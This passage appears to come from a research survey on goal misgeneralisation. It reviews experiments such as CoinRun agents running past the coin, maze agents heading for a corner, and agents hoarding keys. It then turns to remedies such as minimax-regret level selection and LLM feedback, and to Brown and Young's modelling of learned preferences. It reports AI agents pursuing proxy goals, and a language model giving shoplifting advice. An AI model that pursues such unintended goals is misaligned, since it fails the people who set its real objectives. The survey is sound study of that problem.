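Applying Shah and colleagues' definition to this case requires more than the test runs. The network may have learned to dodge monsters and pits but never to recognise a coin away from the end wall. To find out, an experimenter would have to tune it briefly on levels with moved coins and compare it with a network trained from scratch. If the tuned agent learns to fetch the coin much faster, it already had the skill and was using its abilities for something else. If it has no head start, the failure is one of capability, even though its behaviour in the original test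 was the same. The CoinRun researchers acknowledged in 2021 that their agents had failed to learn a general ability to pursue the coin, but thought it more natural to say that the agents had learned the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues also count CoinRun as an example of goal misgeneralisation, although their own replication trained new agents on different coin positions instead of tuning a finished one.

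The disagreement runs the other way for an agent that plays perfectly in training and wanders at random in the test:

| Definition | Runs past the coin to the right-hand end | Wanders at random |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Yes | No: in the gridworld, the odds favoured a device by 20 to 1 |
| Shah and colleagues | Only if brief tuning would teach it to fetch the coin | No, provided that trivial goals do not count |
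| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes | Yes, unless there is a restriction on $R'$ |
| Friedl and colleagues | No if optimality is exact, yes if it is approximate | Yes, unless there is a restriction on $\tilde{U}$ |

Restricting which goals count excludes the wandering agent, and the agents-and-devices method is the only one of the four that expresses this restriction as a number. However, that number is hard to compute for a game like CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues calculated the mixtures only for the gridworld. For the arcade games, they proposed a proxy by hand and considered it sufficient that a plausible one existed, while conceding that other objectives might explain the same runs. For instance, an agent that heads for the right-hand end of a level may be heading for the tall, left-facing wall there.

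## Controlled experiments on game-playing agents

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) set out to produce goal misgeneralisation by training agents on four simple video games. They presented what they believed were the first explicit demonstrations of the failure. They added further tests in the 2022 version of the paper, which lists Langosco as first author.

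All four experiments follow the same design. The researchers train an agent in a game where a proxy goal and the intended goal require the same actions. They then freeze the agent's weights and test it in a changed version of the game, where the two goals require different actions. Finally, they check that the agent still plays skilfully.

Without that last check, a low score could mean only that the agent had broken down. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues describe such a breakdown in CoinRun, where the agent's skills failed after they changed the contrast of the picture it receives. Moving the coin is a gentler change because the pits, platforms and monsters look the same as before. An agent that could get past them in training should still be able to.

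The training levels must also vary, because an agent trained on only a few can memorise sequences of moves and will then fail in any new level, whatever its goal. The team therefore adapted all four games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The agents usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

### Running past the coin

The CoinRun test used new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place, and the agent often ran past it. Reaching the end does not finish a CoinRun level, so an agent that misses the coin still has time to go back for it. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and show an agent jumping against the right-hand wall over and over, with the coin in view behind the agent.

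*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels, and the coin was already at the far right. The 2021 team changed only the test, so the training levels were not designed to produce this result.

Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In a goal failure, it reaches the end but misses the coin. In 2021 they counted both on the test levels, but the 2022 version reports capability failures on the training levels and goal failures on the test levels. The newer capability figure therefore measures how well the agent plays in general, and does not directly show whether it kept its skill on the test levels. The goal failures are some evidence that it did, because the agent has to clear the obstacles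 to reach the end.

The rule will misclassify some runs. It records a capability failure when an agent ignores the coin and dies on its way to the end, and a goal failure when an agent pursues the coin but cannot find a way to reach it and drifts to the end. The rule is still stricter than some later usage. In a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent trains in a small grid with the goal and a patch of lava in fixed positions, and it "gets stuck" when either is moved. The study calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it would be a capability failure under the CoinRun rule.

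A count of missed coins also needs a baseline, since an agent that ignores the coin will still run into many of them. The 2022 version uses an "invisible coin" baseline, which is how often an agent misses a coin it cannot see. An agent completely indifferent to the coin should miss visible coins just as often. Even the agent with the most goal failures missed the coin less often than the baseline. Taken at face value, this suggests that seeing the coin had some effect on its behaviour.

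Other teams' results point towards indifference. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents with a different learning algorithm and a network that had some memory. When they tested the agents on 1,000 runs, the average reward was almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for their crude rightward policy. With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance. They think it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava, so that it survived to pass more coins. The awkward result of 2022 could have a similar explanation, but only if the agent behind the baseline was the weaker player. (The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. One of the 2022 authors confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that the earlier paper had used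 a different baseline.)

### How much variety removes the failure

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, then tested them all with the coin placed at random. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it. One early reader of the 2021 results noted that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels cut the failures to about a third.

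Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000. Many of those would not have taught the agent anything about the coin, because an agent that just runs to the right collects a randomly placed coin more than half the time. If Armstrong and colleagues' figure of 55.5% applies here too, only about 900 levels would have penalised the proxy goal.

However, the 2% figure probably understates how much training on levels with a moved coin the correction took. A CoinRun level ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. An agent that misses the coin and waits at the right-hand wall can spend hundreds of steps there without a reward, whereas a successful run ends much sooner. The levels with a moved coin may therefore have made up far more than 2% of the agent's experience.

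The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common as the coin moved more often. Perhaps the agents had learned that running right was not enough, but were not yet competent at the harder task of finding the coin. The sweep did not test this guess.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in a different way and also found that a little variety was enough to prevent the failure. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could fetch it from anywhere in a test level. So the failure in CoinRun depends on the two goals coinciding almost perfectly in training. Later studies have varied the training conditions much more systematically.

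### Two mazes and a surplus of keys

The first maze experiment, based on an idea of Hubinger's, uses a mouse-and-cheese game. In the original Procgen version, the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. Koch and colleagues always put it in the top right-hand corner during training, then tested the agent on the original game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Here the researchers created the coincidence themselves, so the result is not evidence of how often such coincidences occur by accident. There is good evidence, though, that the agent can navigate. The maze generator never creates loops, so only one route connects any two points, and the agent has to find its way through each new maze instead of just moving up and right to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the experiment in their own gridworld and checked that low scores came from heading for the corner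 and not from an inability to navigate. The maze agent has become a standard subject for researchers who look for goals inside a network.

In both CoinRun and this maze, the agents learned to go to a place when the designers wanted them to go to an object. Koch and colleagues suggest that the place was easier to learn because reaching it takes a simple pattern of actions, such as moving as far right as possible. This explanation fits CoinRun better than the maze, where getting to the corner takes many turns.

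The second maze experiment removed position as a clue by training the agent to reach a yellow gem that could be anywhere in the maze. The test offered a yellow star and a red gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went to the yellow star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. The 2022 version used different objects. Its yellow gem had the familiar colour but an unfamiliar shape, and the agent chose it 89% of the time (n = 102).

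This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to collect gems rather than yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals, so the experiment is better evidence of the inductive biases that led the agent to favour colour than of a failure. But agents don't always favour colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape tended to matter more.

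Matthew Barnett suggested the fourth experiment, keys and chests. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were now useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

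This example differs from the others because the proxy is a step towards the intended goal. An agent cannot open a chest without a key, and it comes across keys more often than it gets rewards. Koch and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the agent came to pursue keys for their own sake.

It is also the weakest of the four demonstrations. Koch and colleagues describe the behaviour but give no failure rate. They do show that the agent collected much less reward in the test than in training, but this comparison is fair only if both kinds of level offer the same number of chests that can be opened, a number limited by whichever is scarcer, keys or chests. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest also loses only time. Koch and colleagues described the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", and a reader proposed "collect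 all the keys and then open all the chests". Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who also rebuilt this game, acknowledge that it is hard to define a proxy goal for it.

### The wall or the direction

The 2022 version of the paper includes two tests of whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. The results differed between two parts of the same network.

The agents learned through an actor–critic method, in which the network produces two outputs. The actor, or policy, picks the next action. The critic estimates from the current screen how much reward the agent can still expect, counting later rewards for slightly less. During training, the learning algorithm makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. The critic therefore shapes the policy, but the agent does not use it to choose a move.

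For the first test, Koch and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In training, an agent at the end of a level was always about to get the coin, so the critic could predict the reward accurately without responding to the coin.

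The researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate, to see which parts of the picture mattered. The wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin. They treated these maps cautiously, because the coin may still have had some effect and it is often hard to tell from a map whether a pixel raised or lowered the estimate.

In the second test, the agent could now walk through the end wall. If the policy was pursuing states the critic rated highly, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through the wall every time it got there (n = 114). In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, at around the 35th time step.

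The policy had therefore learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Koch and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". During training, the coin was always at the wall, and the agent reached both by moving right.

An agent's value estimates can therefore mislead anyone trying to infer its goal. In CoinRun, they would have led to the wrong prediction about the permeable wall. Even with a perfect critic, the policy could still learn a different goal. However, the 114 runs show only how consistently one agent behaved, and other agents trained in the same way might resolve the ambiguity differently. The permeable wall was also unfamiliar to the network, and the agent may have gone through it out of habit, though that would still count against "reach the wall" as a description of its goal.

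In 2021 Koch and colleagues had also examined the critic of a CoinRun agent that Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already trained and analysed. In ordinary levels, the agent's network had a feature that responded to coins and raised the value estimate. When Koch's team moved the coins, the agent ran past them, as the team's own agent had, and the coins generally no longer raised the estimate.

Hilton pointed out that this comparison changed more than the position of the coin. The borrowed agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the modified test levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which may explain some of the difference in the network's responses. Hilton added that the analysis had used the new levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect, so it might have overlooked a coin feature that was still there but weaker.

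Both criticisms concern the analysis of the borrowed agent and do not affect the main experiment, in which the team trained and tested its own agent on Procgen levels. Hilton had "no doubt" that the end of the level was the better description of what the agent was pursuing. The later test with 950 images also avoids the second problem, because it measures the critic's output directly and does not depend on choosing the right features.

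### Whether the agent could have fetched the coin

A sceptic might argue that the CoinRun agent never learned the skill of looking for coins, and that calling this "goal misgeneralisation" overstates it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then tested it on levels with moved coins, where it could ask for help from a second agent that had trained on such levels. In their first attempt, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. It rarely asked when it reached a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

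Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate program to decide when the expert should take over. To see how well any such program could do, they trained it on the test levels, which would not be possible in real use. One version, which received the picture on the screen, called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other version, which received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). It had learned to ask for help near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all.

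That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Asking near ledges worked very well, so the program may not have needed information about coins even if the layer contained some. The experiment also examined only one layer, close to the output. A network could detect the coin in an earlier layer and then discard the information because it didn't affect the next move. Hilton's agent had a coin feature in a middle layer, at least when the coin was in its usual place.

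Under Shah and colleagues' definition, comparing brief extra training with training from scratch would settle the matter. Armstrong and colleagues did something close to this. They used a proprietary algorithm to infer two candidate goals from images of the new levels, and a person chose the one that corresponded to getting the coin. The agent then trained on this goal for 100,000 time steps, whereas their standard agent had trained for 200 million. Afterwards it got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from the standard agent's 59.13%, and it would turn back for a coin it had passed.

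This suggests that the agent was close to being able to fetch coins, though it still missed more than a quarter of them. Armstrong and colleagues did not train a new network for the same 100,000 steps as a comparison. Such a network would probably have done badly, since it would also have had to learn to run, jump and dodge. This is a weakness in the definition, because most of the difficulty of CoinRun lies in getting around the level. Almost any competent player would therefore learn to fetch coins much faster than a beginner, whether or not it had already learned anything about them.

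The sceptic's argument applies equally to the first maze, where the cheese was always in the same corner during training. It does not work for keys and chests, because that agent opened chests throughout training and had clearly learned to do so. Even for CoinRun, the argument is only about what to call the failure, and it gives no reason to expect the agent to be less capable in the test.

### Examples beyond the four games

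Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in other kinds of system, and in cases where the agent more clearly had the skills it needed. In one example, a small grid contains apples, shields and monsters. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it, but if it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

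Shah and colleagues trained some agents only on games of 25 steps, in which there were almost always monsters left, and then tested them on games of 200 steps. Later in these longer games, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on the longer games. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

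This example has two advantages over CoinRun. The agents collected apples in training, so they had the skill to do so, and the training data contained evidence against the wrong goal, since the agents got points for apples and never for shields. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore occur even when the training data distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one. The failure was also partial, as agents trained on short games still pursued apples, but less than they should have.

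In another grid, the agent earns a point for every tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more trees are standing. With $n$ trees left out of a maximum of 10, the probability that a new one appears is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of a new tree growing is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, without a separate test phase or resets. At first it is so clumsy that chopping faster always increases its reward. Once it is good enough to cut down every tree, its reward stays near zero for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training data, and the emptying forest as a new situation that the agent itself caused.

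The agent eventually finds the right strategy, so a critic could reasonably call this ordinary learning by trial and error. But it recovers only because a tree can still grow in an empty forest. When Shah and colleagues set the probability of this to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never got another chance to learn.

They acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to show the failure and so provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. A more informative example is an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built to study how agents learn by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, in an order it did not know in advance. In training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

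Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, losing points at one sphere after another, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did less harm than following the wrong partner. The agent's makers had never rewarded it for following the partner, but they had trained it to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

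The remaining two examples involve older language models. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each example had two unknown values, and the computer asked the user for both before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

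No reinforcement learning took place here, and the model's weights did not change. The ten examples in the prompt served as the training data. The definition is broad enough to cover this case, but continuing a pattern from a prompt is goal pursuit in a much weaker sense than finding a way through a maze. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues include an even weaker example, an image classifier that had seen wolves only in snowy pictures and learned to detect snow. Researchers already called this shortcut learning, and it isn't clear what the language of goals adds for a system that only labels pictures.

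Shah and colleagues call their last case only a "possible example". OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice when asked how to shoplift. Perhaps nearly all the training questions were innocent, so the model earned the same reward for always giving an informative answer as it would have for doing so only when the answer was harmless. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. If they did, the feedback was at fault, and the model had learned what its raters rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that raters had disagreed about such questions, which leaves the case unresolved. The agent that followed its partner is therefore the only clear example in the collection that nobody had designed to fail.

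## Experiments that vary the training

Training one agent in one game can prove that goal misgeneralisation happens, but it gives little evidence about which training produces which goal. Researchers have therefore trained many agents under systematically different conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how often the training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and how those levels are selected. Brown and Young varied the goals that agents learned and the order in which they learned them.

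### Choosing levels by regret

Developers usually train game-playing agents to maximise their average reward on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal if the share of distinguishing levels, $\alpha$, is small enough. They designed a training objective based on regret to avoid this weakness.

A policy's regret in a level is the reward it misses there, compared with the best policy for that level:

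$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a level, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in it, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Regret shows whether a low score comes from a bad policy or a hard level. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse, every policy scores zero and so has zero regret.

The objective is called minimax expected regret. A program called the adversary searches for levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy is then trained to minimise that maximum regret.

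Suppose there are 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the corner in all but 10 of them, so $\alpha$ is 1%. A policy that always runs to the corner gets a reward of 1 in each of the 990 ordinary mazes and, if it never meets the cheese on the way, 0 in the other 10. Its average reward is 0.99. Under random sampling, learning to look for the cheese would add only 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can end before the policy learns this. The policy's regret is 0 in each ordinary maze and 1 in each of the other 10. The adversary therefore selects only those 10, so the average regret is 1 and can fall only if the policy learns to fetch the cheese there.

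The theorem behind this is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment contains. This holds because, if a policy can observe the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the best possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward under every possible distribution shift is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret.

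Nobody needs to know the proxy goal in advance, which is the main attraction of the method. But the theorem does assume that:

- the adversary always finds the worst case (with an imperfect adversary, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error);
- the policy can observe everything relevant about the level;
- every kind of level that occurs in deployment is available in training;
- the reward is correct in those levels, including the rare ones.

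The second assumption fails in many realistic settings. If two levels look identical but require opposite moves, no policy can have zero regret in both. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent has reached the lowest worst-case regret it can, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot reduce its regret further, and learning stagnates. They propose a refined objective to deal with this.

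### How many distinguishing levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese is in the corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones. In the second, the cheese is on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing ones. The third is a version of keys and chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison also trained with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

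The experiments compared random sampling with two existing adversaries. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy a distinguishing level, but its edits could not turn an ordinary level into one.

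The training settings allow a rough estimate of how many distinguishing levels are available to an adversary. The agent plays 256 levels in parallel, so if 1% of levels are distinguishing, each new batch contains two or three. If prioritised level replay kept all of them, they would fill its store of 4,096 levels after about 1,600 batches, and a full run in either of the cheese games draws about 12,000 batches. If 1 in 100,000 levels were distinguishing, the whole run would contain only about 30 of them.

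The adversary also needs an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible score in each level. One version calculated that score exactly, using a program written for each game. The other used the agent's best score so far in the level, which requires no special knowledge of the game.

| Game | Share needed under random sampling | Result with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 1% is enough for every version, and less for some |
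| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Smaller shares are enough |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Smaller shares are enough with exact regret, but ACCEL does worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret did best, largely preventing misgeneralisation in all three games at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000. Prioritised level replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest combination, but in most cases it still improved on random sampling. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, some agents that usually found it still failed at certain positions.

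The exception in keys and chests arises because the estimate of a level's room for improvement depends on the agent's best score there. If the agent has never played a level well, its best score is low and the level appears to offer little room. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high score on them by chance. The adversary therefore passed over these levels, which mattered most, and ACCEL made the problem worse by filling the store with copies of the wrong levels.

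An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest scores does not work either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the first and third games. In the first, about 80% of the stored levels had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

The thresholds in the table are specific to the systems tested. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to remove most of the failures. The threshold for the dish game also depends on how the agent receives its observations. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, even random sampling was fairly robust at small shares. Longer training also helped, but only to a limited extent. At a share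 of 0.1% in the dish game, random sampling gradually stopped producing misgeneralisation after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, random sampling still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the adversaries did after 200 million.

If there are no distinguishing levels, an adversary that only selects or copies levels has none to amplify. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when $\alpha$ was zero. Developers can therefore do without a list of proxy goals, but they still have to think of the relevant variations, such as moving the cheese, and use a generator that can produce them.

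### When the new levels come without rewards

Minimax regret also needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. Two earlier studies tried to manage without one.

Armstrong and colleagues inferred their two candidate goals for CoinRun from unrewarded recordings of the first 50 time steps of 50 levels with moved coins. Their algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced one reward function for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The agent trained on the reward function the human chose got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two rewards, which needed no human choice, got it in 65.42%, still more than the standard agent.

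Averaging works well in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then carry on to the end. It would work less well for goals that conflict. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrives at its candidates. The test covers only one game, and it is unclear how many candidates a more complicated task would need before the right one was among them.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of the human. They trained an agent in the mouse-and-cheese maze for 50 million steps, then showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of its runs and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the answer included the point that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places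 and had GPT-4 pick the better run from each pair. They trained a reward model on about 1,800 of these comparisons. Finally, they trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the original reward.

They repeated this with the cheese confined to regions of different sizes in the top right-hand corner. The method improved performance in mazes with randomly placed cheese for seven region sizes, most of all at size 4. It made no difference at size 1. The reward model could penalise running to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in those mazes the cheese was always in the corner. Better feedback therefore does not help if the agent never meets a situation in which the feedback would differ.

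GPT-4 correctly judged whether a run had reached the cheese in 77% of cases, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. The authors see this as a promising sign that a model can supervise tasks it cannot perform. The result is modest, since half the runs in that test had reached the cheese and guessing would have scored about 50%.

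### Preferences between objects

The experiments so far all have an intended goal, such as reaching the cheese or the coin. Brown and Young asked more broadly whether one can predict what an agent will pursue in new situations from its training history, even if no one would call the result a mistake.

Their agents learned to reach a single object in an 8 by 8 maze. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible goals. The reward was 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one goal each. Copies of each agent then trained on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. Blue would have added little, since red and blue play equivalent roles in the agent's input. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in all. For the later modelling work, Brown and Young trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor,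 an object with no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. An agent trained on red crosses might have to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, for example, and its training did not determine which it should prefer. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 games with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

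An agent could easily behave erratically in such a test. Brown and Young therefore checked whether each agent's choices were coherent, in the sense that a single score for each object could account for them. They used the Elo system, which chess players use for rankings. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent picks $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

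Suppose an agent picks a blue cross over a red ring in 76% of games, which corresponds to a 200-point difference in their scores. If it also picks the red ring over a black plus in 76% of games, the blue cross must score 400 points more than the black plus, and the agent should pick the blue cross over the black plus about 91% of the time. An agent that preferred the black plus to the blue cross would be incoherent, because no set of scores could fit all three results.

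For each agent, the researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the agent's preference was smaller than 10 percentage points, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty-four scores therefore summarise most of what an agent does across 276 kinds of test, and such a compact summary makes it useful to speak of a behavioural objective. The result does not show that the network represents a goal, because a network that steered towards certain shapes and colours, more strongly towards some than others, would also pass the test.

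### Early goals persist and block later ones

On average, the agents followed shape more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. This may help explain why the agent trained on a yellow gem in the 2021 maze experiment followed colour. Black influenced the agents least of the colours, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

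Agents also retained goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. To check that this was a general pattern, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in the feature of interest. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents that had never trained on them.

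When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value the shared feature more and hardly learned to value the new one. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses far less than an agent that trained on red crosses alone. The learning curves suggest that this is because an agent that already heads for red objects will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses, so the reward does little to make it learn about them. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases where the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued, it did not drop at all.

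Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light. In the maze agents, blocking also makes the order of training matter. Swapping the two stages could change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

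Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without looking at the agent. They call the method latent policy gradients. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer instead of observing directly, and a policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to a policy increases its reward most. The method simulates a greatly simplified version of training:

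1. It gives each agent ten latent variables, $w$, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. They all start at the same value.
2. It assigns each object a value, $v = \phi \cdot S w$. Here $\phi$ is a list of ones and zeros recording the object's colour and shape, and $S$ is a table of numbers that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another.
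3. It converts values into choices. The probability of reaching object $a$ before object $b$ is $e^{v_a}/(1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b})$, where the 1 allows for reaching neither.
4. It simulates each stage of training in 100 small steps, changing $w$ so that the simulated agent becomes more likely to reach its goal. A term that favours some randomness, with strength $\tau$, stops the agent from becoming perfect. The second stage starts from the values that the first one produced.
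5. It uses the final values to predict the agent's choices for all 276 pairs.

The researchers adjusted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value, 57 numbers in total, to make the predictions match real agents as closely as possible. The same 57 numbers apply to every agent, while each real network has 4.8 million weights.

A simple case shows how the method reproduces the observed effects. Without a distractor, each stage raises the goal object's value to $1/\tau$. Suppose that $1/\tau$ is 1, all variables start at 0, and every feature is learned at the same speed without affecting the others. An object's value is then the sum of its colour and shape values, and any increase is split equally between them.

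| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training adds the other 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red rises to 0.75, and the cross gets 0.25, half of what it would have had without the first stage. The diamond stays at 0.5 because the second stage doesn't affect it. Reversing the order would give the diamond 0.25 and the cross 0.5.

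Agents learn some real features faster than others. In the fitted model, the learning strength was 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. This order matches the two agents described above, one of which followed crosses over red and the other red over diamonds. The match does not count as a successful prediction, because the researchers had fitted the model to these agents among others.

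Better evidence comes from agents the researchers left out of the fitting. The table compares the method with two simplified versions and a baseline that gives the three outcomes equal probability. The numbers measure the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so lower is better.

| Test | Full method | Ignores the order of stages | Uses only the last stage | Equal probabilities |
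|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training histories | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Fitted on one stage, tested on two | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Fitted without distractors, tested with them | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The second row shows the most demanding test, because the model had no data from any agent with two stages of training. It still predicted those agents' preferences much better than the baseline did. The version that used only the last stage did clearly worse in every test, which confirms that earlier training has a lasting effect. The version that ignored order did almost as well as the full method, so order effects, though real, explain little of the overall variation.

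When fitted to all the data, the method scored 0.151. Fitting one value per feature directly to each agent's observed choices gave 0.125, the best possible score for any method that adds up separate values for colour and shape. The method therefore covered about 89% of the distance between the baseline and that limit. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when the comparison left out games in which the agent reached neither object.

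Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Averaging over many histories partly makes up for this, but individual examples, such as the agent that preferred red to diamonds, might differ if the training were repeated.

### From mazes to large models

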